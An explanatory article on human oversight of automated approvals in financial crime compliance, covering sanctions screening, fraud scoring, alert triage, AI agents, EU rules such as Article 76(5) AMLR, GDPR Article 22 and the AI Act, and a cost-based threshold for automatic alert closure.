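# Human oversight of automated approval in financial compliance

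## How payments and alerts are approved, and where people come in

Financial crime compliance is the work that banks and payment firms do to detect and prevent money laundering, terrorist financing, fraud and dealings with people or companies under sanctions. The law requires these firms to identify their customers, monitor their accounts and report suspected crimes to the authorities. This work involves a very large number of small decisions, most of which are approvals, such as letting a company open an account, allowing a payment or dismissing a warning about a customer. Software has long prepared these decisions, and it now makes many of them alone. An automated approval occurs when a system releases a payment, clears a match against a sanctions list or closes a warning without a person reviewing that case.

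Human oversight is anything people do to keep automated approvals correct and within set limits. It can mean reading every file, or choosing a threshold once a year and checking a sample of the files that fell below it.

### One payment

Suppose, as an invented example, that a furniture importer in Lyon wants to pay €18,000 to a new supplier in Turkey.

The bank made its first decision about this payment when the importer opened an account. Staff and software had to establish who the company was, who owned it and what business it expected to do. In the European Union, these customer checks are standard, simplified or enhanced, depending on risk. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) sets out the details in *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), which it has sent to the European Commission for adoption. According to National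 Law Review's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority Finalises Three Technical Standards on AML/CFT Requirements* (2026), the draft standards also cover screening for politically exposed persons (holders of prominent public office) and their relatives and close associates. Software typically looks up the registers, compares the documents and proposes a risk rating, and a person decides the doubtful and high-risk applications. A wrong refusal leaves an honest business without an account, while a wrong approval undermines every later control, because those controls compare the customer's behaviour with a false profile.

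The check continues after the account is opened. AMLA published its final guidelines on monitoring customers on 2 December 2026. In *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*, Abbott Pugh (2026) highlights the passages where AMLA expects firms to consult company registers and to review a customer when its ownership changes.

Once the importer submits the payment, sanctions screening software compares the names in it with official lists of people and organisations under sanctions. To allow for misspellings and names from other alphabets, it also flags near matches, many of which concern somebody else with a similar name. If nothing matches, the software lets the payment through. Otherwise the payment stops and an analyst compares birth dates, addresses and company numbers. Here the supplier's director shares a surname and an initial with a listed person but is twenty years younger,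 so the analyst clears the match. If the analyst had wrongly held the payment, the furniture would have arrived late and the bank could have apologised, but a single wrong release may put the bank in breach of sanctions law. Comparing names can also miss a sanctioned owner behind a company whose name is not on the lists. The final AMLA guidelines, as Abbott Pugh quotes them, therefore call for monitoring that picks up evasion "through intermediaries, ownership or control structures".

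Fraud scoring checks whether the same payment involves a thief who has taken over the account or a swindler who has talked the customer into paying. A statistical model weighs factors such as the device, the amount and whether the payee is new, and produces a score within moments. There is no time for a person to review most payments, so the bank sets cut-offs in advance. Payments with low scores go straight out, those with middling scores require the customer to confirm, and those with high scores wait for a fraud analyst. The approval limit is the boundary an institution sets between cases a system may decide alone and cases that must go to a person. Wrongly refusing a payment leads to an irritated phone call, while wrongly approving one can lose money that thieves move on before anyone tries to recall it.

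The importer's €18,000 scores low, and the money leaves.

### One alert

The bank's duty continues after the payment has gone through. EU law requires firms to continuously review their business relationships for unusual or suspicious activity, according to AMLA's *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026). Transaction monitoring is the part of this review that covers movements on the account, and it can take place before, during or after a payment. Over the next month, the importer sends the same supplier four more transfers of about €18,000, far more than its usual purchases. The monitoring system raises an alert, a notice that a payment or customer may need investigation. If it had not, nobody would have looked at the transfers, and they would in effect have been approved. A missed case is suspicious activity that a firm approves, closes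 or never raises as an alert.

The alert goes to first-level triage, a quick review by a junior analyst. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) list what the analyst works from: the rule or score that triggered the alert, the transactions around it, the customer's file, the institution's own policies and any earlier cases. They say the analyst can dismiss the alert, keep the customer under watch or escalate the case. Escalation means passing a case from the system to a person, or from a junior to a senior reviewer. In a survey of mainly European banks in late 2017, EY (2018) found that between 69% and 85% of alerts, depending on the type of business, went no further than triage. Two thirds of investigators worked on triage and only 22% on deeper review.

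It is also the stage at which institutions most want to use automatic closure, in which the system records an alert as not suspicious and ends the case without human review. AMLA's June 2026 draft monitoring guidelines allowed this under certain conditions. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026), firms could close alerts automatically only where automated analysis had found nothing suspicious or unusual and no other material sign of risk. That requirement is less strict than it sounds, because it relies on the same kind of analysis whose reliability is in doubt.

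The importer's alert is harder to resolve, so a second-level investigator takes it up. She asks for invoices, looks into the supplier and finds that the importer has won a contract to refurnish a hotel. She closes the case as a false positive, an alert on activity that turns out to be legitimate. If the invoices had been forged, the bank would have had to file a suspicious activity report, a confidential report that a firm must send to the authorities when it suspects crime. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) cites benchmarks showing that such a case takes about two hours on average and up to 21 hours if it is complex.

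Mistakes at these last stages are harder to see than mistakes with a payment. An unnecessary escalation takes hours of work and may lead to a report on an innocent customer, which adds to the authorities' workload. Axelsen and colleagues note that firms in Denmark filed more than 80,000 reports in 2023 and that fewer than half received any follow-up. Wrongly closing an alert lets laundering continue and breaches the firm's duty to report, but it causes the firm no immediate trouble and nobody complains. In the standard process that PwC (2019) describes, an alert that staff consider not suspicious receives "no further work".

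### Rules, scores and agents

The software in this process is of three kinds, and large institutions often run them together.

Fixed rules are the oldest method of raising alerts. A rule might raise an alert whenever a customer sends five or more transfers to one foreign payee within 30 days, totaling more than €75,000. Anyone can read such a rule and see why it raised an alert, but a launderer who learns it can avoid it by stopping at four transfers. Rules also flag legitimate customers, since an importer's payments for a hotel contract may look the same in the account as laundering.

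Statistical models learn from past cases and give each payment, customer or alert a score. They can weigh many weak signs at once, which rules do badly, but it is harder to explain why a particular case got its score. A score only affects the outcome once someone sets a cut-off. Models also carry over errors in the decisions they learned from, so if analysts used to close a certain type of alert too readily, a model trained on those closures will tend to make the same mistake.

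An AI agent uses a language model and software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Given an alert, it can fetch the customer's file, search the transactions, compare them with policy and write up the case with a recommendation. Axelsen and colleagues built a prototype with a Danish start-up that was applying for a crypto-asset licence, and tested it on public data from a marketplace for digital collectibles. In one case file, the agent described a new wallet trading back and forth with the same counterparty for $60 to $65 each time, below the level that triggers identity checks, and gave sham trading as the likely explanation. The designers used ordinary rule logic for the fixed checks and the language model mainly for explanation and supporting analysis. This division is sensible, but a prototype tested on marketplace data is weak evidence of how well the approach would handle a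 bank's live alerts.

An agent typically fails by writing a fluent account of a case that contains a wrong amount or an invented policy. Torres and colleagues tried to limit such errors by making the language model cite stored evidence for each major claim. They then altered one fact in the case, for instance by removing a link to a risky counterparty, and checked whether the recommendation and its reasons changed. On synthetic data, their system had an F1 score of 0.62 out of 1 on the alerts that called for escalation. F1 combines the share of these alerts that the system finds with the share of its escalations that are right. A score of 0.62 means that the system missed at least 38% of these alerts or that at least 38% of its escalations were wrong. This was the best result among the methods they compared, but it would be weak evidence for letting the system close cases alone.

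Because an agent takes actions as well as assigning scores, an institution has to decide its authorised scope, which is the full set of actions, data, customers and case types it has permission to handle. For example, an agent might have permission to read files and draft reports for retail customers, but not to release a payment.

### What people do

An analyst can decide each case. The software gathers the evidence and may recommend an outcome, but only the analyst can close the case. The law may require a person to be involved in certain decisions.

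A person can instead supervise while the system decides and acts. The supervisor watches the decisions, reopens alerts whose closure looks odd, and can stop the whole system. How well this works depends on what the supervisor can see and how much time they have to act, and they may have no time when payments settle in seconds.

The remaining role is to set limits beforehand and test the results afterwards. CBUAE's *Automated Transaction Monitoring* (2021), guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, illustrates this role. The compliance officer, the money laundering reporting officer or senior management must approve changes to the monitoring system. Firms should test the system before and after they introduce it and aim to review the programme at least once a year. They should also have someone independent confirm that tools for cutting false positives are not "inadvertently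 suppressing instances of reportable suspicious activity". People in this role may never see the importer's alert, but they decide how the system handles thousands like it.

### Why institutions automate

Most alerts are false positives. The usual figure is 95%, which Retail Banker International says "keeps popping up", but it is poorly sourced. In *Solving the billion dollar banking problem*, Sudan, who was working for a software vendor, repeats it from a legal journal. *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, a blog post by another vendor, Sanction Scanner, attributes a range of 85–90% to the research firm Everest Group and a figure above 90% to McKinsey. All these figures are second-hand and come from companies that sell software meant to reduce false positives.

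EY surveyed banks directly. In retail banking, 14% of alerts led to a report to the authorities, compared with 6% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in financial markets, so between 86% and 99.8% of alerts ended without one. The survey is old, the banks supplied their own figures, and the percentages move in steps of about five points, which implies about twenty respondents. The false-positive rate also depends on how it is defined. In retail banking, 86% of alerts produced no report but only about 76% stopped at triage, and either figure could be called the false-positive rate. A more serious problem is that all such rates count an alert as false because somebody closed it, and some of those closures were presumably wrong. A range of 85% to 95% is therefore a usable estimate of how many alerts come to nothing, but not of how many were truly innocent.

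For example, a bank that receives 10,000 alerts a month and spends 20 minutes on each would need about 3,333 hours of work, or some 26 analysts working 130 hours a month. If 95% of the alerts were false positives, the equivalent of more than 24 of those analysts would spend their time on 9,500 false alerts, and the rest would handle the 500 that matter. At the 30 to 45 minutes per alert that Sanction Scanner quotes, the bank would need 39 to 58 analysts.

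If software closes the 6,000 alerts that look least risky, the bank saves 2,000 hours a month, the work of about 15 analysts. But if 1% of those closures are wrong, the bank misses 60 alerts that mattered, which is 12% of all those it needed to find.

Even so, more than two thirds of the banks in the 2017 survey had invested, or planned to invest, in tools that score alerts or close them automatically. In a separate survey of Nordic banks, EY found that they expected more alerts over the following two years and that most planned to invest in AI. The number of alerts depends partly on how a system counts them. Axelsen and colleagues' rules produced more than three million alerts from about 816,000 marketplace transactions, partly because each trade has a buyer and a seller and can trigger several rules at once.

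### Where the positions part

There are three competing positions on automated approval. The first is that a person should decide every consequential case and software should only prepare it. The second is that the system should decide alone within limits that people set according to risk and test against results. The third is that software itself must enforce the limits, so that a system cannot exceed its authorised scope whatever it concludes about a case.

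They part on four questions, all of them at least partly open to evidence:

- Do human reviewers notice when the system is wrong? The measure is the catch rate, the share of a system's wrong approvals that a reviewer notices and reverses. The worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt.
- Can a bank find out what its automatic closures missed? The usual method is below-threshold testing, in which people examine a sample of activity that the system did not raise or closed itself, to estimate the missed cases.
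- What does automation do to the staff who used to decide? Psychologists speak of a sense of agency, a person's experience of being the one who controls an action and its result, and an analyst who signs off a machine's conclusions all day may have less of it.
- Do limits in software hold once the system is at work, with real customers, awkward cases and people trying to get round them?

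## The case for a human decision on every consequential case

Supporters of this position hold that an analyst must decide every consequential case and answer for the decision, whatever the software recommends. A case is consequential if a mistake would do serious harm and be hard to undo, such as when a customer loses an account, money reaches someone under sanctions, or the bank stops investigating a real launderer. Supporters do not expect analysts to review every card payment.

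### Why a person should decide

Suspicion is a judgement about what an activity means. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624*, which applies from 10 July 2027, sets no numerical test for it. Under Article 69, a firm must report when it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that money comes from crime, whatever the amount. The grounds include the customer's characteristics, the pattern of transactions, the origin of the funds and "any other circumstance" the firm knows of.

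An open list like that is hard to turn into a rule or a score. In the furniture importer's case, the bank learned of the hotel contract only because an investigator went looking. An AI agent could also request and read an invoice, but someone would still have to decide whether the explanation was good enough.

Wrong suspicions can do great harm to customers. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch foundation that campaigns on privacy, told AMLA that banks in the Netherlands threaten to block or close accounts "at the slightest pretext". In advice that Privacy First quotes, the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, also warned that financial institutions sometimes discriminate and that a person without a current account cannot participate fully in society. These complaints concern banks' conduct in general, including decisions that staff made, so they are better evidence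 of how much customers can lose than of people deciding more fairly than software.

Customers also have little chance to correct a wrong suspicion. Article 73 forbids a firm to tell them that it is assessing or has reported their transactions. The bank can ask the importer for invoices, but the importer cannot answer a suspicion that the bank must conceal. Only someone inside the bank can notice a mistake before the report goes out. The compliance officer must send that report, and in some countries can be personally liable for failures. Supporters conclude that an identifiable person should read the case before the report is sent.

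### Article 76(5), condition by condition

Article 76(5) of the regulation allows firms to make decisions by automated means, including with AI, if they meet three conditions.

The system may process only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence. That chapter includes ongoing monitoring, so the system should be able to use transactions as well as identity documents and ownership records. Data the firm bought for marketing would be excluded. It is less clear whether the system may use information passed on by other banks, because the regulation covers those exchanges in a separate chapter.

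This condition gives some support to human decisions. Article 69 requires a firm to assess a transaction against every relevant fact it knows or holds. If the bank holds a relevant fact that the system is not allowed to use, the system cannot make the full assessment and a person has to complete it. How often this happens will depend on how broadly supervisors and courts read the due diligence chapter.

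**Meaningful human intervention.** A person must be meaningfully involved in any decision to:

- start, refuse or continue a business relationship;
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one for somebody who has no continuing relationship with the firm, such as a walk-in money transfer;
- increase or reduce the due diligence that the firm applies to a customer.

The list covers approvals as well as refusals. A bank could not let software alone open the importer's account or move the company to lighter checks. The intervention must "ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of the decision, and a person who signs a file without reading it cannot do that. However, Article 76 does not define "meaningful" intervention. The words "any decision" suggest that a person must be involved in each case, but a firm might argue that a prompt review afterwards is enough.

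Customers may obtain an explanation of a decision and challenge it, except where it relates to a suspicious activity report. A bank that drops an importer because a model rated it too risky must therefore be able to give reasons and reconsider. The exception protects investigations, but it also prevents customers from challenging errors where they could be most damaging. Privacy First proposes an independent complaints body, such as an ombudsman, with access to confidential information and the power to intervene. It could examine a secret suspicion without revealing it to the customer, which an ordinary complaints procedure cannot do.

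The list in Article 76(5) does not mention closing an alert or releasing an ordinary payment for an existing customer. It would strain the wording to say that a bank decides to continue a relationship every time it closes an alert and leaves the account open. The lawmakers referred to suspicion reports in the next condition, so they had that process in mind and still left alerts off the list. They also called for human oversight elsewhere when they wanted it, as in Article 75, which lets firms share AI-generated information only if the process had "adequate human oversight".

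Article 76(5) is better read as not requiring a person to decide each alert. Closing an alert would fall under the article's list if it also changed something on that list, for example by lowering the importer's risk rating and with it the checks that the bank applies. Article 77 requires a firm to record every assessment of possible suspicion, including the circumstances it considered and the result, whether or not a report follows. A bank must therefore be able to show why it closed an alert, but software can write that record.

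### AMLA's guidelines on automatic closure

AMLA's June 2026 draft guidelines confined automatic closure to alerts that looked harmless on automated analysis. According to EY's *Die Anforderungen an die kontinuierliche Überwachung der Geschäftsbeziehung und der Transaktionen*, a German summary of the draft, the logic behind the closures also had to be traceable and the closure mechanism had to be under effective human oversight.

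On that account, people oversee the mechanism and need not read each case. This is closer to the view that a system may decide within limits that people set.

The draft also covers what those people must understand. PayTechLaw's *AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships* (2026) reports that firms must be able to explain and verify a system's outputs and remain accountable for monitoring decisions. Firms should check a supplier's default settings before adopting them, and should not rely on an external tool for material monitoring decisions unless they sufficiently understand how it works. Staff should be able to assess the results critically and escalate concerns.

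In its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), the Electronic Money Association, the trade body for electronic money and payment firms, notes that the draft does not require full technical interpretability. It asks AMLA to confirm that firms need no access to source code, model parameters or training data. This is reasonable for a single case, because an analyst can dispute a closure from the transactions and the stated reasons. It is less reassuring for the system as a whole, because a bank that knows little about the training data will find it harder to anticipate which kinds of customer the model misjudges.

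Privacy First objects that the draft never requires human intervention to be meaningful. EY's summary refers to "effective human oversight", which partly addresses the objection, but the phrase applies to the mechanism and not to the individual decision. Privacy First does not think more human review would solve the problem, because it doubts that people can judge the output of automated systems at all. It argues that people tend to believe the computer, especially when it confirms their prejudices. It wants AMLA to prohibit automated systems for detecting crime until they are mature. If its doubt is justified, having an analyst review decisions at the end of the process would not really protect customers.

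The conditions that EY and PayTechLaw describe come from the June draft, on which AMLA took comments until 3 September 2026. The final guidelines, which Abbott Pugh quotes, govern wherever they differ from the draft. Privacy First also argues that AMLA may clarify the regulation but not add to it. If that is right, the guidelines cannot extend the list in Article 76(5) to cover alerts.

### When a score is already the decision

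The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is broader. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Article 76(5) appears to be such a law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

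The SCHUFA judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (case C-634/21, December 2023) made it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm what the software recommends. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighed the applicant's data and said that the lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

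The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have had no duty to explain a decision to the applicant, and the lender could not have explained the score.

The same reasoning could apply to a supplier that rates bank customers for money-laundering risk. If the bank closes nearly every account that the supplier rates as high-risk, the rating may count as the decision, even if a bank employee formally makes it. The Court did not set a percentage above which reliance counts as strong. Reviewers may agree with most ratings because they follow them blindly or because the ratings are usually right. To find out which, a bank has to check what its reviewers do when a rating is wrong.

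SCHUFA provides less support for human review of automated approvals. Article 22 protects the person affected by the decision, and a launderer whose alert the system closes has no reason to complain. The victims of the underlying crime are not parties to the decision. Article 22 also protects only natural persons, so the importer's company could not rely on it, although a sole trader could. Data protection law therefore supports human involvement when a bank refuses or drops an individual, but it gives little support for requiring a person to close every alert.

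### Fraud detection and credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on uses it classifies as high-risk. The list of these uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, but that entry expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The list does not name banks' monitoring for money laundering. An AI system that helps refuse someone a €2,000 loan therefore comes under the high-risk rules, while one that closes an alert about €2 million generally does not. The list makes more sense as protection for people who might lose access to something they need, and was not designed to protect the public from crimes that a bank overlooks.

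Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

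These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring. The AI Act does not generally require a bank to follow Article 14 when closing alerts, but the bank may adopt it as a standard.

### What makes an intervention meaningful

Some firms leave the final decision to a person even where the law does not clearly require it. FIS, an American supplier of banking technology, offers an AI agent for financial crime investigations that cannot close a case without an analyst's confirmation. Commerzbank, one of Germany's largest banks, has a stated rule that a person makes the final decision.

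Both arrangements determine who makes the final decision, but how much work the analyst does before making it depends on the working conditions the bank creates.

An analyst who works 130 hours a month and must confirm 3,000 recommendations in that time has 2 minutes and 36 seconds for each. That may be enough to see that two people with the same surname have different birth dates, but it is not enough to read a set of invoices and compare them with six months of transactions.

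The analyst also needs information from outside the system under review. An agent's summary may be well written and still leave out the one transfer that matters, so the analyst should have the original transactions, the customer's file and any evidence against the agent's recommendation. A bank could also have analysts record their own view of some cases before they see the recommendation. This would take longer, but it would show whether analysts reach the same answer as the agent independently.

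A competent reviewer knows the customer's business as well as the software. Privacy First asks that the employee who deals with a customer know that type of customer and the sector. An employee who knows only the monitoring system may see five transfers to a furniture company that look just like those in last year's laundering case, without knowing that a hotel order can produce several large payments in a month.

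Finally, the reviewer needs authority to reverse the result and must be able to use it in practice. Suppose an analyst can accept a recommended closure with one click but must write two pages and find a manager to reject it. The analyst formally has a choice, but the bank has made rejecting the recommendation much harder than accepting it. Targets for the number of closed cases have the same effect. A bank that takes this condition seriously would require comparable reasons for accepting and rejecting a recommendation and would not count a reversal against the analyst's productivity.

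### Cost and delay

The usual objection to human review is that it is too slow and expensive. The Electronic Money Association told AMLA that most payment firms monitor transactions mainly after execution, because checking them beforehand could delay legitimate payments while staff investigate. The problem is greatest for instant payments and for firms with very high volumes. The association represents companies that would pay for more checks, including PayPal, Revolut and Wise, but it is plainly right about timing.

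Supporters can concede this for ordinary payments and still defend human decisions on alerts. If most monitoring happens after the money has moved, customers do not usually have to wait while an analyst decides whether to close an alert. When a bank holds a payment on suspicion, the regulation already allows for some delay. Under Article 71, the bank must hold the payment until it has submitted its report and followed any instructions from the authorities. If it receives no contrary instruction within three working days, it may proceed after assessing the risk.

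Delay remains a problem, because thousands of harmless alerts can hold up the few that matter while a launderer continues to use the account. The June draft required firms to assess alerts without undue delay and in order of risk, as CMS notes. Software can help by putting the riskiest cases first without closing any. But if nobody reaches the lowest-ranked alerts for six months, the bank has in effect approved the activity without a decision.

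The objection about cost is harder to answer. In the earlier example, automatic closure of 6,000 alerts saved the bank 2,000 hours a month. Suppose software prepares those files and an analyst spends five minutes on each rather than 20. The bank then needs 500 hours a month, or about four analysts, and keeps three quarters of the saving. This is an attractive compromise if five minutes is enough to catch the system's mistakes, but otherwise the bank is paying for reviews that add only the appearance of human judgement.

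Even a bank that pays for a human decision on every consequential case leaves part of the decision to software. Its analysts can decide only the cases that a monitoring system has selected from millions of transactions.

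## The case for automatic approval within limits set by risk

A bank's software approves most activity without human review because the monitoring system raises no alert. People set the threshold for alerts, and hardly anyone objects. Supporters of automatic approval argue that setting a second threshold, to separate alerts that need a person from those that don't, is the same kind of decision. A bank could eliminate its weakest alerts by making its monitoring rules less sensitive, but if software closes them instead, the bank has a record it can review later.

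The comparison is good but not perfect. The monitoring rule flags a pattern that can be a sign of crime, so an alert gives the bank a hint it would not otherwise have. The bank needs a better reason to disregard that hint than the fact that it already ignores other transactions.

### Scarce attention

The better reason is that analysts have limited time. Reviewing 1,000 alerts at 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours. If one of those alerts is suspicious and analysts recognise 80% of suspicious cases, the bank can expect to find 0.8 cases. If analysts spend the same hours on alerts of which 5% are suspicious, it can expect to find 40. A bank will therefore find more crime if its analysts focus on the alerts most likely to be suspicious than if they review every alert with equal care.

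PYMNTS quotes John Hurley, a US Treasury official, making a similar point about paperwork: "Every hour spent documenting a non-SAR is an hour not spent protecting Americans". (A SAR is a suspicious activity report.) The argument depends on how banks use the time they save. If a bank closes its weakest alerts automatically and then dismisses the analysts, it saves money but doesn't find any more crime.

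Supporters also think that people are more useful working on the system than confirming its obvious results. Suppose an analyst notices that payments from hotel suppliers cause 300 false positives a month, which take 100 hours to close one at a time. Finding the cause, changing the rule and testing the change might take a week, and the saving continues for as long as the new rule works. The analyst might also notice that the software is too lenient with newly opened companies, which nobody would learn from confirming individual closures.

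### How a bank sets the limits

A bank can start with alerts that analysts have already investigated in full. It runs the scoring model over them, sorts them into bands by score and counts how many in each band were suspicious. The invented bank with 10,000 alerts a month, 500 of them suspicious, might get this result:

| Score band | Alerts a month | Suspicious alerts | Share suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
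| Lowest | 4,000 | 2 | 0.05% |
| Low | 3,000 | 18 | 0.6% |
| Middle | 2,000 | 120 | 6% |
| High | 1,000 | 360 | 36% |

The bank then decides which bands of alerts the software may close. Closing the lowest band saves 1,333 hours a month, the work of about ten analysts, and misses two suspicious alerts. Adding the next band saves another 1,000 hours and misses 18 more suspicious alerts.

A score alone is not enough to decide an alert, so banks can add limits that apply whatever the score. A value cap sends an alert to a person if the money involved exceeds a set amount. The cap should apply to the total over a period, because a customer can split a large sum into small payments. The furniture importer's five transfers of €18,000 total €90,000, so a cap of €50,000 over 30 days would send that alert to an analyst even if the model detected nothing unusual.

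The bank can also exclude whole groups of customers or types of crime from automatic approval. New customers are an obvious choice, because the model has little history to compare their behaviour with. Terrorist financing is another, because tiny sums can do enormous harm. Mandatory escalation is similar but depends on the facts of the particular case. An alert goes to a person if the customer has been the subject of an earlier suspicion report or the police have asked about the account.

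Some alerts are too weak to investigate but not quite safe to dismiss. The bank's software can hold such an alert dormant, keeping it open but sending it to someone only if new activity appears, such as a second odd transfer from the same source. But holding an alert can cause the bank to miss a reporting deadline. In the United States, a firm generally has 30 days to report after it first detects facts that may justify a report, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect, according to FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that administers the country's main anti-money-laundering law. A weak alert may not start that period by itself, but the bank would struggle to argue this if it had held the relevant facts for six months. Dormancy is therefore safest for alerts that the bank would have been willing to close anyway.

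### When closing is cheaper than reviewing

We can express the choice of band as a simple calculation. Let p be the chance that an alert is truly suspicious, L the cost of a missed case, and c the cost of one review. Let r be the catch rate, here the share of wrong closures that a reviewer would notice.

If the software closes the alert, the expected loss is pL. If a person reviews it, the bank certainly pays c and still misses a suspicious case with probability p(1 − r), so the expected cost is c + p(1 − r)L. Automatic closure is cheaper when

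pL < c + p(1 − r)L

Taking p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves prL < c, and therefore

p < c/(rL)

Suppose a review costs $25, a missed case costs $50,000 and the catch rate is 0.8. The limit is then 25/(0.8 × 50,000) = 0.000625, or one suspicious alert in every 1,600.

The lowest band in the table, at one in 2,000, narrowly qualifies for automatic approval, because reviewing its 4,000 alerts would cost $100,000 a month and prevent an expected $80,000 of losses. The next band is far from qualifying. Its review would prevent an expected $720,000 of losses for $75,000.

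With these numbers, the bank can automate much less than one might expect when 95% of alerts are harmless. In the earlier example, software closed 6,000 alerts and was wrong on 1% of them, an error rate 16 times the limit. To justify those closures at the same review cost and catch rate, the bank would have to believe that a missed case costs no more than $3,125.

The limit rises as the catch rate falls. If reviewers recognise only 20% of suspicious cases, the limit is 0.0025, or one in 400, and the bank may close more alerts automatically, because a review that finds little is worth little. A bank with careless reviewers therefore has a better argument for removing them than a bank with good ones, even though it might do better to improve the reviews. The whole calculation depends on actual catch rates, which have to be measured by experiment.

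Reviewers can also open needless investigations. If each review has a 2% chance of starting one that costs $500, the expected cost of a review increases by $10 to $35, and the limit rises to 0.000875.

### Where the rule fails

The calculation requires a probability, but many models produce scores that can't be read as one. A model may still be good at ranking alerts from least to most suspicious. A score of 0.0005 is calibrated if about five in every 10,000 alerts with that score turn out to be suspicious. Small errors matter at this level. If the analysts who produced the counts in the table had missed one suspicious alert in five, the true share in the lowest band would be 0.000625, exactly at the limit. The bank would need to test thousands of closed alerts to detect the difference.

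L is a more serious difficulty because the duty to report does not depend on what a missed case would cost. EU firms must report suspicions whatever the amount, as the previous section explained. American firms must report when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it meets one of the legal criteria, such as being designed to evade reporting rules. A bank may decide where to look hardest, but it may not fail to report something it already has reason to suspect because missing it would cost little.

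Even a private estimate of L is likely to be too low, because most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose a missed case costs the bank $50,000 if the regulator discovers it, and the regulator discovers one in ten. The bank's expected cost is then $5,000, and its limit rises tenfold to 0.00625. The second band in the table, which has 18 suspicious alerts a month, now qualifies as well. The regulator's failure to discover most missed cases lowers the bank's expected cost without reducing the harm to crime victims.

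The rule also depends on p staying constant, and criminals have an incentive to raise it. A launderer can send test payments, see which ones lead to questions and keep to a pattern that does not. Suppose a gang learns how to stay in the lowest band and produces 100 suspicious alerts there in a month. The band now holds 102 suspicious alerts out of 4,100, or about 2.5%, which is 40 times the limit. A gang can exploit a mistake in a threshold every day until somebody changes it, but it cannot predict when a tired analyst will make a mistake.

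For these reasons, the rule is best used to prevent automatic closure in any band of alerts that fails the test on realistic numbers. If a band passes, the bank still needs the value caps and exclusions, and it should send a random sample of the closed alerts to analysts so that no pattern is completely safe for a criminal.

### Routing cases between software, analyst and supervisor

The rule offers only two choices, but a bank can also decide who should see a case. In *Neutralizing Structural Inequality in the Nigerian FinTech Sector*, Said (2026) tested a system that does this for payments made through the shop agents who provide basic banking in much of Nigeria. Rural agents often have poor mobile connections, so their payments time out and they try again. A fraud model can wrongly flag the repeated attempts as an attack.

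In Said's design, software decides routine payments. When its decision on a rural payment is uncertain, it first runs an automatic check, such as a one-time code, and sends the case to an analyst if the decision is still uncertain. New and blacklisted accounts go straight to a senior supervisor. The analyst may receive at most 15% of cases and the supervisor 2%. As the analyst's queue fills up, the software raises the penalty it applies to human review and passes on fewer of the uncertain urban cases, while rural ones keep their priority. If the supervisor has no time left to review a blacklisted account, the software refuses the payment.

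That last choice matters because every system needs a default for when its supervisors are busy, and a default of approval would let a criminal get a payment through by flooding the queue. Under Said's default, customers, including honest ones, bear the consequences when there are too few supervisors.

Said set the cost of a missed fraud at ten times that of a human review, so the software could decide alone when it was at least 90% confident. This matches the c/(rL) rule with a perfect reviewer, which permits a one-in-ten chance of error. With the costs and catch rate in the alert example, the rule would require 99.94% confidence.

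On the test data, the software decided 92.8% of payments, the analyst 6.7% and the supervisor 0.5%. The software alone caught 66% of frauds, while the system with the analyst and supervisor caught 91%. The software alone was right about 98% of non-rural payments but only 79% of rural ones, and routing reduced that gap from 19.4 percentage points to 2.9. As a result, rural customers waited an average of 15 minutes.

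The results are weaker evidence than they look because both the payments and the reviewers were simulated. Said adapted the payment simulator to include rural and urban regions and a fraud rate of 8.21%. The simulated analyst was designed to be highly accurate on rural connection problems, and the supervisor was an "oracle" on legal and regulatory matters. Much of the improvement therefore comes from assuming that the reviewers would make correct decisions. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that sending cases to whoever knows most about them can achieve more than assigning them at random.

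The model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 0.83 percentage points, which Said describes as near-perfect calibration. That may well be good enough for a limit of one in ten, but it is 13 times the entire limit of 0.0625% in the alert example. The average also does not show how large the error is among the lowest scores.

A routing system can also respond to missing evidence. Torres and colleagues designed their triage system to list the facts that support a recommendation, those that contradict it and any that are missing, and to suggest what to ask for next. An alert with a low score but no invoice on file could lead to a request for the invoice.

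### Payments that must arrive in ten seconds

Instant payments leave no time for an analyst to review them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), the recipient's bank must make the money available within 10 seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. An analyst who takes 20 minutes to review a sanctions match would miss that deadline. If the payer's bank gets no confirmation within the 10 seconds, it must immediately restore the payer's account as if the payment had never happened.

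Euro-area banks have had to receive instant euro payments since January 2025 and send them since October 2025. Payment and electronic money institutions in the euro area must do both from April 2027.

The lawmakers had noticed that when banks screened the names in every instant payment, the software flagged a very large number of payments. Staff could not check the matches in time, so the banks rejected the flagged payments, even though most of the matches were false.

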